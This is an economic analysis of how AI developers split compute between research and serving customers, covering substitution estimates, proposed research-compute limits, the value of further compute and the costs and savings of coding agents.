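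Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using far more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is 2.58, which means companies use six times as much compute per researcher when the price of compute halves relative to wages. With any value above 1, a company short of one input can largely replace it with the other.

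Their second estimate counts experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute. The number a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, because these experiments need more compute as the largest models grow. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding only experiments or only researchers has no benefit.

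The same history can produce both results. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use six times as much compute per researcher, and the largest models also need six times as much compute. In terms of raw compute, companies have replaced a lot of labour with machines. But each near-frontier experiment now costs three times as much relative to a researcher's wage, and companies still run the same number per researcher. The higher price has not led them to replace experiments with people, so the elasticity is zero by this measure.

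Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two specifications. They note that if the first were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate. But the second has a serious data problem. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

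Wu's later work suggests that one third is far too low. Denain and Wu put final runs at about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending, which implies that other research cost about nine times as much as those runs. The same error every year would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the decade would.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the calculation with different samples and methods.

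| Sample or method | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price changes predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

With different compute prices, the first estimate falls below 1, where compute and researchers are no longer good substitutes, although the paper describes the results as similar in every case. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

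The disagreement matters less than it seems if research's share of compute rises only from 50 to 70 percent. The next table uses the standard production function from the paper to show how research effort changes when compute rises and the number of researchers stays the same. It assumes that compute and researchers contribute equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1.4 times the compute | Effort with 10 times the compute |
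|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | × 1.19 | × 4.6 |
| 1 | × 1.18 | × 3.2 |
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | × 1.08 |

Good substitution barely improves the result when compute increases slightly, but it makes a large difference when compute increases tenfold. The pessimistic case is worse than the last row shows if the developer also enlarges its final training runs. If research and training compute both grow by a factor of 1.4, the developer can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, so it gets the one-time gain from a larger run but no faster research.

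### Weighing the inputs to research

Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method, weighting each research input by its share of spending. If a company gets the most research it can for its money, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research. With constant returns to scale, an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, so if compute is half the research budget, one percent more compute raises research effort by half a percent.

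By the earlier estimates, compute made up 42 to 57 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Cottier and colleagues (2024) that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves up to two thirds for compute. If compute's share is between 42 percent and two thirds, 1.4 times the compute would raise research effort by 15 to 25 percent, so Gan's elasticity of 0.5 looks reasonable.

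A company's spending shares reflect what it believes its inputs are worth, and it may be wrong. These shares can also understate the value of compute during a shortage, because if a developer can't buy all the chips it wants at the contract price, another chip is worth more to it than that price.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort by multiplying each input's growth by its share of spending and adding the results. Staff at the leading companies have doubled or tripled each year and chips have grown 3.3-fold, so they assume total effort triples each year. They also assume algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on an estimate for pre-training. Under these assumptions, efficiency grows in proportion to effort, so 18 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms 18 percent more efficient.

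That would be worth only 0.7 ECI points, compared with 1.7 from better methods in the earlier calculation. The earlier figure is larger because it assumes that all the growth in research effort comes from compute and that methods improve faster. With the lower figure, raising research's share of compute from 50 to 70 percent would eventually add 2.0 points instead of 3.0. The true figure could also be higher, since estimates of algorithmic progress that include post-training go up to tenfold a year.

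Another way to measure the growth of research effort is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of research spending. But no suitable price index exists for AI research, where computing gets cheaper every year and salaries don't. Companies also don't publish how they split their research budgets between staff, experiments and research agents. It is also unclear whether larger models require larger experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates rest on different assumptions about this.

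Companies could find out how much more compute would speed up AI progress by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. A survey would be cheaper still, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Cunningham and colleagues cite no completed survey of this kind. The surveys they do cite ask how much AI tools speed up people's work, which is of little use for estimating the value of another chip. In one of these, by METR, technical workers estimated a 1.4- to 2-fold gain.

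### Companies with less compute

Comparing the leaders with companies that have much less compute provides a rough check. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes 20 months. Yet the AI Futures Project estimates that American AI leads China's in capability by only four to eight months. If a company's lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute gap, 1.4 times as much compute would put a company only 0.6 to 1.2 months ahead.

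This comparison probably understates how much extra compute helps a leader, because followers can copy its work. Epoch AI thinks that a follower may need several times less compute if it trains on the output of a leader's models. Followers can also rebuild a leader's inventions from limited public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

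A developer at the frontier has fewer people to copy from, so it depends more on its own experiments. Most of Epoch AI's examples of major innovations, including reasoning models and the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), came from companies with a lot of compute. Those companies could also pay for the best researchers, so compute alone doesn't explain the innovations.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. If many useful discoveries need little compute, giving researchers 40 percent more compute may not lead to many more discoveries.

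### The costs of moving compute

A developer that raises research from 50 to 70 percent of its compute gives up 40 percent of its serving compute and, at unchanged prices, 40 percent of its revenue. That loss can reduce how much compute it buys the next year. Suppose it pays for half of each year's compute from the previous year's revenue and raises the rest from investors. If its better models bring in no extra revenue per chip, its research compute is 40 percent above the original plan in the first year, 12 percent above in the second and 4 percent above in the third. The gain eventually disappears, leaving the developer with 29 percent less total compute than planned.

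In the long run, research compute would be 24 percent higher than under the original plan if revenue paid for a quarter of the company's compute, but 36 percent lower if revenue paid for three quarters. Cunningham and colleagues say that investors largely finance the leading companies' budgets based on their expectations, which makes a shift towards research cost less for now. But investors may invest less when revenue falls by 40 percent. Better models would offset some of the loss by bringing in more revenue from each chip still serving customers.

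Customers who lose 40 percent of their compute lose less than 40 percent of the value they get from it if they give up their least important uses first. In Gan's model, the value of AI services rises with the square root of both compute and model quality, so this cut lowers the value by 23 percent. Model quality would have to rise by two thirds to make up for it.

Serving customers also helps research by providing feedback, which a developer would lose entirely if it turned away all its customers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that real-world use speeds up feedback and learning, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. The AI Futures Project's proposal for limiting research would address the same effect by stopping companies from training on customer data. Neither source quantifies the value of this feedback, so the estimates above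 leave it out.

Safety measures can also use up some of the added compute. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). If it covered all research, it would use up the equivalent of 1.6 months of compute growth, more than half of what a developer gains by raising research's share of compute from 50 to 70 percent.

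### Disputes over research compute at OpenAI

Research teams also compete with each other for compute. In a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in early 2026, ten current and former OpenAI employees said the company had shifted resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits", and people close to the company said that researchers outside language models often received none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the video and image generators Sora and DALL-E also felt neglected.

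Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left the company in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study how a model can keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more compute and staff. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reportedly disagreed with his approach and thought existing language models were more promising.

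Chen rejected the claim that OpenAI had turned away from long-term research. He said that foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. If he meant all of OpenAI's compute, his statement is hard to reconcile with its 2025 spending, because all research together took only about half. He may have meant research compute alone, or counted work on the next language model as foundational. OpenAI also planned to use a larger share of its compute for training in 2026, so the statement could have been closer to the truth by then.

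Both sides could be right if OpenAI spent heavily on long-term research into language models while giving other long-term projects too little compute. The refused requests show that the company had more research ideas than compute to test them, but not that those ideas were worth more than the work OpenAI chose instead. Pachocki evidently thought at least one of them was not. If OpenAI moved compute from customers to research, its leaders would still decide which projects received it, and they would probably put more language-model research ahead of projects like Tworek's.

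### What limits on research compute would do

Several recent proposals would instead move compute from research to customers. Under one option from the AI Futures Project, developers would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results. This would leave 5 percent for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the effective share is about 10 percent.

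Cutting research's share of compute from 50 to 10 percent reduces research compute by a factor of five, which equals 14 months of growth at the fourfold annual rate. In Gan's model, this cut lengthens the 18-month period to about 28 months, or to about 33 months without any help from the safety work.

Taking compute away from research changes the pace of progress much more than adding a similar amount. Cutting research's effective share by 40 percentage points delays the end of the period by 10 months, while adding 45 points brings it forward by 3.4 months. This is because the cut divides research compute by five, while the addition less than doubles it.

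The AI Futures Project thinks most of the extra time from a fixed percentage would come while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and better AI could help with safety research. Another of its options would restrict developers to using models for AI research that were trained at least nine months earlier, which would slow progress more when AI is highly capable.

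*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof, 2026) proposes a hard cap on each developer's total research compute, with a progressive tax on amounts below it. Such limits would have less lasting effect if they were temporary, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving while they applied, and progress would be unusually fast once governments lifted them.

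The reverse happens to a developer that increases its research share only briefly. If it returned to its old share after a year, it would lose about half of its lead in methods over the following year, and its next final training run would be no larger than originally planned.

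## Would transformative AI keep the value of extra compute high?

If AI could do most of the work of skilled people, extra compute could stay very valuable even though each addition improved the models less than the last. Revenue figures so far suggest that doubling research compute raises the revenue from each serving chip by very roughly 40 percent, which corresponds to a value exponent (β) of about 0.5. The evidence is poor, and estimates of β range from below 0.2 to about 1. Much of the value would go to people other than the company that bought the chips.

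### Patel's argument

Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Patel said he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run a country of actual human geniuses. Employers pay people about $50 trillion a year in wages, and chips could run many copies of an AI worker more able than most of those people. If a bank or a drug company did not want to hire the copies, the copies could found their own companies or work on AI research. Another copy would be worth buying as long as its work was worth more than the compute it used, however far returns had diminished.

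Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 will have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. An agent that never stops works about 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so these agents would work as many hours as roughly 145 to 750 million people. Global wages of $50 trillion a year, divided among about 3.5 billion workers, average $14,000 each. At that wage, the agents' work would be worth $2 trillion to $11 trillion a year.

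That figure assumes that an agent gets as much done in an hour as an average worker and that someone would buy every hour at the old wage. Today's models are not that productive, since none of the six that Hong tested on real tasks met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Patel did not claim that the geniuses would arrive within two years. He thought Amodei's caution about buying compute made sense if they were still a long way off, and said this caution fitted a ten-year forecast better than Amodei's own.

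Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more than spending $300 billion. When Patel mentioned a competitor buying a trillion, Amodei conceded "some gain" but returned to the risk of bankruptcy. He also said the industry as a whole was already heading for the sums Patel had in mind. He expected it to build about 300 gigawatts of capacity in 2029, at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt each year. That is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, or 6 to 9 percent of the world's wages.

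Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks there will never be enough compute to satisfy demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. He estimated that 10 to 20 million people use AI agents, compared with about a billion who use ChatGPT. OpenAI had raised $122 billion that year, much of it for infrastructure, so he had an interest in believing this. Anthropic's unmet demand supports his view for now, but a shortage only shows that customers want more compute at today's prices, and gives little idea of what they would pay for ten times as much.

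### From a logarithm to a power law

Suppose capability rises by *k* points whenever compute grows tenfold, and value grows tenfold whenever capability rises by *m* points:

capability = constant + *k* × log₁₀(compute)

value = constant × 10^(capability/*m*)

Putting the first equation into the second gives

value = constant × compute^(*k*/*m*)

Logarithmic returns in capability therefore become a power law in value, with a constant elasticity of *k*/*m*. If *k* is 9 and *m* is 15, ten times the compute makes the output four times as valuable, whether the budget starts at $1 billion or $100 billion.

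With an elasticity of *x*, the next dollar of compute adds *x* times the average value per dollar. If a company's compute creates $6 of value per dollar on average and *x* is 0.5, the next dollar adds $3. This is Patel's point about geniuses. Returns diminish whenever *x* is below 1, but the next dollar can still be a good investment if the average is high enough.

We can answer Amodei's question with the same formula. Raising compute spending from $300 billion to $1 trillion multiplies value by 3.33^*x*, and the table shows how much value the first $300 billion must create each year for the other $700 billion to pay for itself. The exponent *x* covers every effect of extra compute, including running more copies, whereas β covers only the improvement in each serving chip's work.

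| Elasticity of value (*x*) | Value at $1 trillion, relative to $300 billion | Value needed from the first $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.35 | $1,990 billion |
| 0.5 | × 1.83 | $850 billion |
| 0.75 | × 2.47 | $480 billion |
| 1 | × 3.33 | $300 billion |

Even in the top row, the first $300 billion would have to create only about $2 trillion in value, equal to 4 percent of the world's wages. AI that could do most skilled work would probably create that much. The extra compute would then be worth its price to the world as a whole, though not necessarily to the company buying it.

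### Estimating β from revenue

In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project observes that revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If ten times the training compute adds *k* points, β is *k*/15. The low, central and high estimates of *k* (7, 9 and 15) give β values of 0.47, 0.6 and 1.

This method overstates β because β measures revenue per unit of serving compute, and companies also earned more by using more chips to serve customers. Better techniques let each chip do more work, and some of those techniques would have come without extra research compute. AI use was also spreading, so revenue would have grown somewhat even with the same models.

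Anthropic's accounts make it possible to correct for the number of chips. Its revenue grew 14-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but its revenue per dollar spent on serving paying customers grew only sixfold, from about $1.1 to $6.8. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute by 2026, revenue per unit of compute used to serve those customers grew about 4.2-fold.

Two other growth figures serve as a check. OpenAI's revenue run rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, according to Sacra. The table assumes that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year throughout and that ten times the compute adds 9 points.

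| Basis | Growth | ECI points per tenfold growth | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's rule | – | 15 | 0.60 |
| Anthropic, revenue, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | × 14 | 12 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic, revenue per dollar of serving compute, same period | × 6.0 | 18 | 0.50 |
| Anthropic, revenue per unit of serving compute, same period | × 4.2 | 22 | 0.40 |
| OpenAI, run rate, August 2025 to August 2026 | × 3.1 | 29 | 0.31 |
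| Anthropic, run rate, July to October 2026 | × 1.23 | 39 | 0.23 |

Correcting for serving compute reduces Anthropic's figure by a third to almost a half. The corrected figures are probably still too high, because scarcity and compute bought in advance helped raise revenue per serving dollar that year. The same correction would eliminate the effect for OpenAI, because its serving costs grew faster than its revenue in 2025 even though its models improved a great deal.

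The effect of wider adoption is harder to remove. Customers already using Claude in 2025 spent about nine times as much a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Total revenue in the third quarter rose about 12-fold, so new customers probably brought in about 25% of that revenue. But existing customers may spend more because Claude has improved or because more of their staff use it, and β should include only the first effect.

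In one respect, however, the corrected Anthropic figures of 0.4 or 0.5 are too low. The value of 9 for *k* counts only the benefit of a larger final training run, but research compute is also used for experiments that improve methods. By the earlier estimates, raising research compute by a factor of 1.4 eventually adds 2 to 3 ECI points, or 14 to 20 points per tenfold increase. That would raise the figures to between 0.6 and 1.1, though the full gain takes several years to arrive, and rivals may have caught up by then.

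The value of extra compute can be estimated without relying on prices or customers, from how useful AI is to its own developers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each ECI point has made AI research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, research productivity rises with compute to the power of 0.34. They think the return has been increasing, and that at 15 percent per point (a power of 0.55) AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or staff. The underlying data are engineers' own reports. Anthropic employees said their coding speed-up rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months, but AI Futures suspects they overestimate it.

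A β of about 0.5 is a reasonable middle value for these estimates. The best share of compute spending for research would then be a third, compared with half if β were 1. However, the estimates all come from AI models that still need supervision. AI that can replace an employee might be worth much more than AI that assists one, in which case β would rise as AI approached that ability.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

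Designing a drug faster does not help much if the clinical trial still takes a year. Economists call such bottlenecks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of economic growth around them, in which total output *Y* depends on the output *Yᵢ* of many different tasks:

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so even if all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

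How much this limits AI depends heavily on σ. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a review that found a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. The next table applies both ends of that range to an economy where AI does half of all tasks and the output of the other half stays fixed.

| Increase in the output of AI's tasks | Total output, σ = 0.45 | Total output, σ = 0.87 |
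|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | × 1.7 | × 2.9 |
| 1,000-fold | × 1.8 | × 13 |
| Unlimited | × 1.8 | × 103 |

Going from ten times as much AI work to a thousand times as much adds almost nothing to the economy at the lower value, but more than quadruples it at the higher value. Workers freed from the tasks AI does could move to the others, which could as much as double these figures. The range is also only a rough guide to σ, because substitution between capital and labour differs from substitution between tasks when firms can automate more tasks.

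Jones and Tonetti find that past growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks. They estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. When they simulate AI as a continuation of this history, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they instead simulate the whole economy automating as quickly as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060, once AI has taken over the last tasks that were holding back output. The paper is still preliminary. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic".

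Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up substantially only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor, argues that this will happen sooner than Jones allows and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links.

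Bottlenecks also don't rule out a large one-time gain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* points out that if AI took over many tasks within a few years, output could jump to a much higher level and growth could be explosive for a while, even if it later returned to normal. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can keep accelerating despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

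Patel's copies of a genius would remove weak links in management, design and research, and they could avoid the slow habits of existing companies by founding their own. They would still depend on factories, building permits and medical trials. The argument is therefore strong for AI that can do nearly everything, including physical work through robots, but much weaker for AI that excels only at desk work.

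Some tasks that AI can do will also be too expensive to automate completely. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), firms choose how accurate to make their AI. The last improvements in accuracy cost far more than earlier ones, so firms often do best by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people. For tasks that involve interpreting images, automation would pay for itself on only about 11 percent of the wages paid for that work if each firm developed its own system. The share rises sharply when one supplier spreads the cost of development over the whole economy, as the big AI developers do.

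### Falling prices

If copies of a genius-level AI became plentiful, the price of their work would fall. The developer's revenue would rise with the number of copies only if a 1 percent price cut increased use by more than 1 percent. When tasks are weak links, meaning that the least productive ones limit total output, use rises by less than 1 percent, so adding copies would reduce revenue.

Suppose an economy has an income of $100, σ is 0.5, and half the income pays for tasks that AI does. If extra compute raises AI's output tenfold and sellers compete freely, total income rises to $182. But the revenue of those selling AI's work falls by two thirds, from $50 to $16.50, while the people and machines doing everything else receive $165.

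This fall in revenue would not start immediately. As long as people still do most of the same work, an AI developer competes with them and can charge close to their wages. Chips shipped through 2027 could run enough agents to supply 4 to 21 percent of the hours that the world's workforce does, although the share would be much larger for office work alone. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued, agents would supply as many hours as all the world's workers after another one to two years.

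So far revenue has kept up with supply. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rose about fivefold, from about $16 billion in mid-2025 to more than $86 billion a year later, slightly faster than agent capacity grew. But the models also improved by about 14 ECI points over that year, so customers paid about the same per unit of capacity for better work. According to Big Technology, Brockman expects prices to keep falling in the long run and the best models to remain the most expensive.

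Starting new companies could delay the fall in prices, because AI copies could do work that nobody does today instead of competing for existing jobs. There is little sign of this yet. Patel said that coding agents had led people to start many projects but had not produced a visible renaissance in software.

### How much value a developer keeps

A customer will pay more for the best model only to the extent that it beats the alternative. Suppose the AI Futures Project's rule also holds for value, so that 15 ECI points make a model's work ten times as valuable. If a rival's model costs the same to run and the rival sells it at cost, a developer can keep at most the following share of the value of its model's work:

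share kept = 1 − 10^(−lead/15)

It can keep up to 71 percent with an 8-point lead, up to 26 percent with a 2-point lead, and nothing without a lead.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by about four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This gap gives the leading companies considerable room to charge more than open models cost. The leading closed models are much closer to each other, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 164 in September. Their makers both charge high prices mainly because neither sells at cost.

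A follower that stays a fixed number of points behind takes a fixed share of the value, so the leading developer's revenue still grows in proportion to the total value. Open models therefore lower the revenue a developer gets from each unit of serving compute, but they don't lower β unless the gap narrows. Epoch AI found that the gap had stayed roughly constant until early 2026. Leaders could make it harder for followers to keep up by withholding their best models, whose output followers use for training.

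Epoch AI reports that the six leading Chinese AI companies, several of which release open models, earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, an 8-point gap would explain only a 3.4-fold difference in revenue, so other advantages, such as having more chips, must matter too. The revenue comparison leaves out customers who run open models on their own hardware and the price cuts that open models force on closed ones.

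Value may also move to the companies that build products on top of AI models. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said at the same conference as Brockman that this could happen as open models catch up. He expects businesses to reserve expensive models for managing and checking work, and to use cheaper ones for most of the work itself. A developer could respond by running its own geniuses, as Patel proposed, and keeping the profits of the companies they founded. But rival developers' geniuses could found competing companies, and customers would again receive much of the gain.

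### The speed of adoption

Amodei told Patel that large companies adopt even an easy product like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months later than individual developers. He said their lawyers have to approve it, their staff need access and someone has to change the security settings. Patel called this explanation "cope". He argued that AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee, since it can read a company's files in minutes and share what it learns with every other copy. He added that a firm that has vetted one copy can hire more without risking a worse worker.

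Adoption has been fast where AI is clearly useful. The Indian Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. The share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 to 25 percent between April and August, according to Epoch AI. But most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity, so a firm can buy AI quickly and still take years to reorganise around it.

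Patel is probably right that some of the delay comes from what the models can't yet do. If so, better models will shorten it, and β will look higher for a few years as customers catch up. In Amodei's slowest plausible scenario, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when the industry earns a few hundred billion dollars, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030. Even two years is a long time to pay for compute at trillion-dollar rates, but slow adoption delays the value of the work more than it reduces it.

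### Gains from overtaking a rival

Patel's answer about a competitor buying $1 trillion of compute concerns private gains. Suppose two developers divide a market in proportion to their compute, and one of them buys $1 trillion a year. The other gets 23 percent of the market if it buys $300 billion and half if it buys $1 trillion. The additional $700 billion pays for itself only if the market is worth at least $2.6 trillion a year, since it adds 27 percentage points of market share.

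The second developer's share would rise by the same 27 percentage points, from 50 to 77 percent, if its rival had stayed at $300 billion. In this example, the rival's $1 trillion of spending leaves the second developer worse off but doesn't make matching it any more worthwhile. Patel's answer depends on a further assumption, such as that customers abandon a company completely once it falls far enough behind.

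If the two developers each buy $1 trillion of compute instead of $300 billion, each still has half the market, but together they spend $1.4 trillion more. Society gains only if the extra compute creates at least that much value for someone. With an elasticity of 0.5, it does if the original $600 billion of compute already created $1.7 trillion of value a year.

Private incentives can therefore lead developers to buy too much compute or too little. Developers racing for customers in a large, settled market could each profit from buying compute even if the spending was wasteful overall. If AI cured diseases, a developer would buy too little compute, because it would compare the cost with its own revenue and ignore the benefit to patients.

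## Which uses could repay very large compute budgets?

Of the uses that could absorb much more compute, only programming has demonstrably earned billions of dollars. The returns from AI research and drug discovery are partly demonstrated. AI has saved developers some compute and helped design drugs that did well in trials, but nobody has shown that either use would repay a budget many times larger. Profits from companies run largely by AI agents are still conjectural, as is any large income from the new mathematics AI is already producing.

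### Programming

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Coding agents also use far more compute than chatbots. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding takes 1,000 times as many tokens as code reasoning and chat, according to Quartz (2026). Token counts exaggerate the difference in cost, because agents mostly process stored text, which costs much less than processing new text. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August and people used 1.4 trillion, but more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from stored text, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

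Running many agents can still be very expensive. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent program OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents at once for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens, which cost $1.3 million, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. If the agents ran without a break, each cost about $18 an hour. Turning off a faster, more expensive mode would have cut the bill to about $300,000, or about $4 an hour per agent.

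OpenAI paid for Steinberger's agents as a research investment, so the bill shows what agents cost, not what customers will pay. Ordinary subscriptions bring in much less. OpenAI lets OpenClaw users run agents for $23 a month, which would buy less than six hours even at the $4 hourly rate. Anthropic stopped its own subscribers from using OpenClaw because it thought flat fees could not cover the compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*.

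It is less clear how much customers gain from the extra code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. If this relationship held, ten times as much code would lead to only about 1.8 times as many releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users. But public releases leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which may be where much of the benefit lies.

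It would be hard to repay $1 trillion of compute a year, the sum Amodei and Patel discussed, from programming alone. If the world has about 30 million programmers, they or their employers would have to spend an average of about $33,000 a year per programmer. That is affordable for a highly paid engineer in California but close to the whole salary of many programmers elsewhere. Spending on that scale would probably require agents that replace much of a programmer's work or let non-programmers create software.

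### When an agent pays for itself

Suppose a company gives an agent a task that would take a skilled employee two hours. The employee checks the result and, if the agent has failed, does the whole task. The company saves money when

*p* × *w* × *h* > *a* + *w* × *c*

where *p* is the agent's success rate, *w* is the hourly cost of the employee, *h* is the number of hours the employee would need, *a* is the cost of running the agent and *c* is the number of hours spent checking.

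OpenAI's reported results for GPT-6 Astra give a realistic success rate and running time. The model completes 72.6 percent of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and takes about 40 minutes per task. At Steinberger's $18 an hour, 40 minutes costs $12. The table assumes the employee costs $100 an hour, so the task costs $200 without AI.

| Agent's success rate | Saving per task, 30-minute check | Saving per task, 60-minute check | Highest agent price per hour that breaks even, 30-minute check |
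|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | –$12 | –$62 | $0 |
| 50% | $38 | –$12 | $75 |
| 73% | $84 | $34 | $144 |
| 90% | $118 | $68 | $195 |

The saving depends more on checking time than on the price of compute. Doubling the agent's hourly price would reduce the saving by $12, while another half-hour of checking would reduce it by $50. The extra half-hour would also raise the success rate at which the agent breaks even from 31 percent to 56 percent.

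The best agents may cost more than $18 an hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher uses more than $600 of agent work a day at customer prices, and that the top tenth each use more than $7,000. The average must therefore be at least $940. The company's research agents work about 25 hours for every eight-hour day of human work, which implies at least $38 per agent-hour if all these figures refer to working days. At that price, the saving at a 73 percent success rate falls only from $84 to $71.

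Missed failures reduce the saving more. If the employee missed a quarter of the agent's failures and each missed failure later cost the company $1,000, the saving would drop from $84 to $30.

A company can avoid much of the checking if a computer can test the result. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, four independent attempts would produce at least one success 94 percent of the time and cost $48, slightly less than one half-hour check by the employee. In practice the gain is smaller because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same difficult tasks. Automatic tests still let a company increase reliability by spending more on compute, which partly explains why programming became the first big market for agents.

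Cheaper compute would save the company in this example little. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the $12 run would cost less than $1 a year later, saving the company only another $11 per task. An AI developer's income from the same work would fall by more than 90 percent, so to earn as much as before, the developer would have to sell 13 times as much work or better work.

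Better chips have helped lower costs, but the next generation will probably help less. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, but that its successor will do only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300. These are theoretical capacities, and in one test the GB300 reached about half its predicted speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

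### AI research

AI developers stand to gain unusually much from using their own agents, because a small improvement in efficiency saves a lot of money when a company spends billions on compute. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, writes programs, scores them automatically and builds the next versions from the best ones. Google reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. For a company spending $50 billion a year on compute, that saving would be worth $350 million a year.

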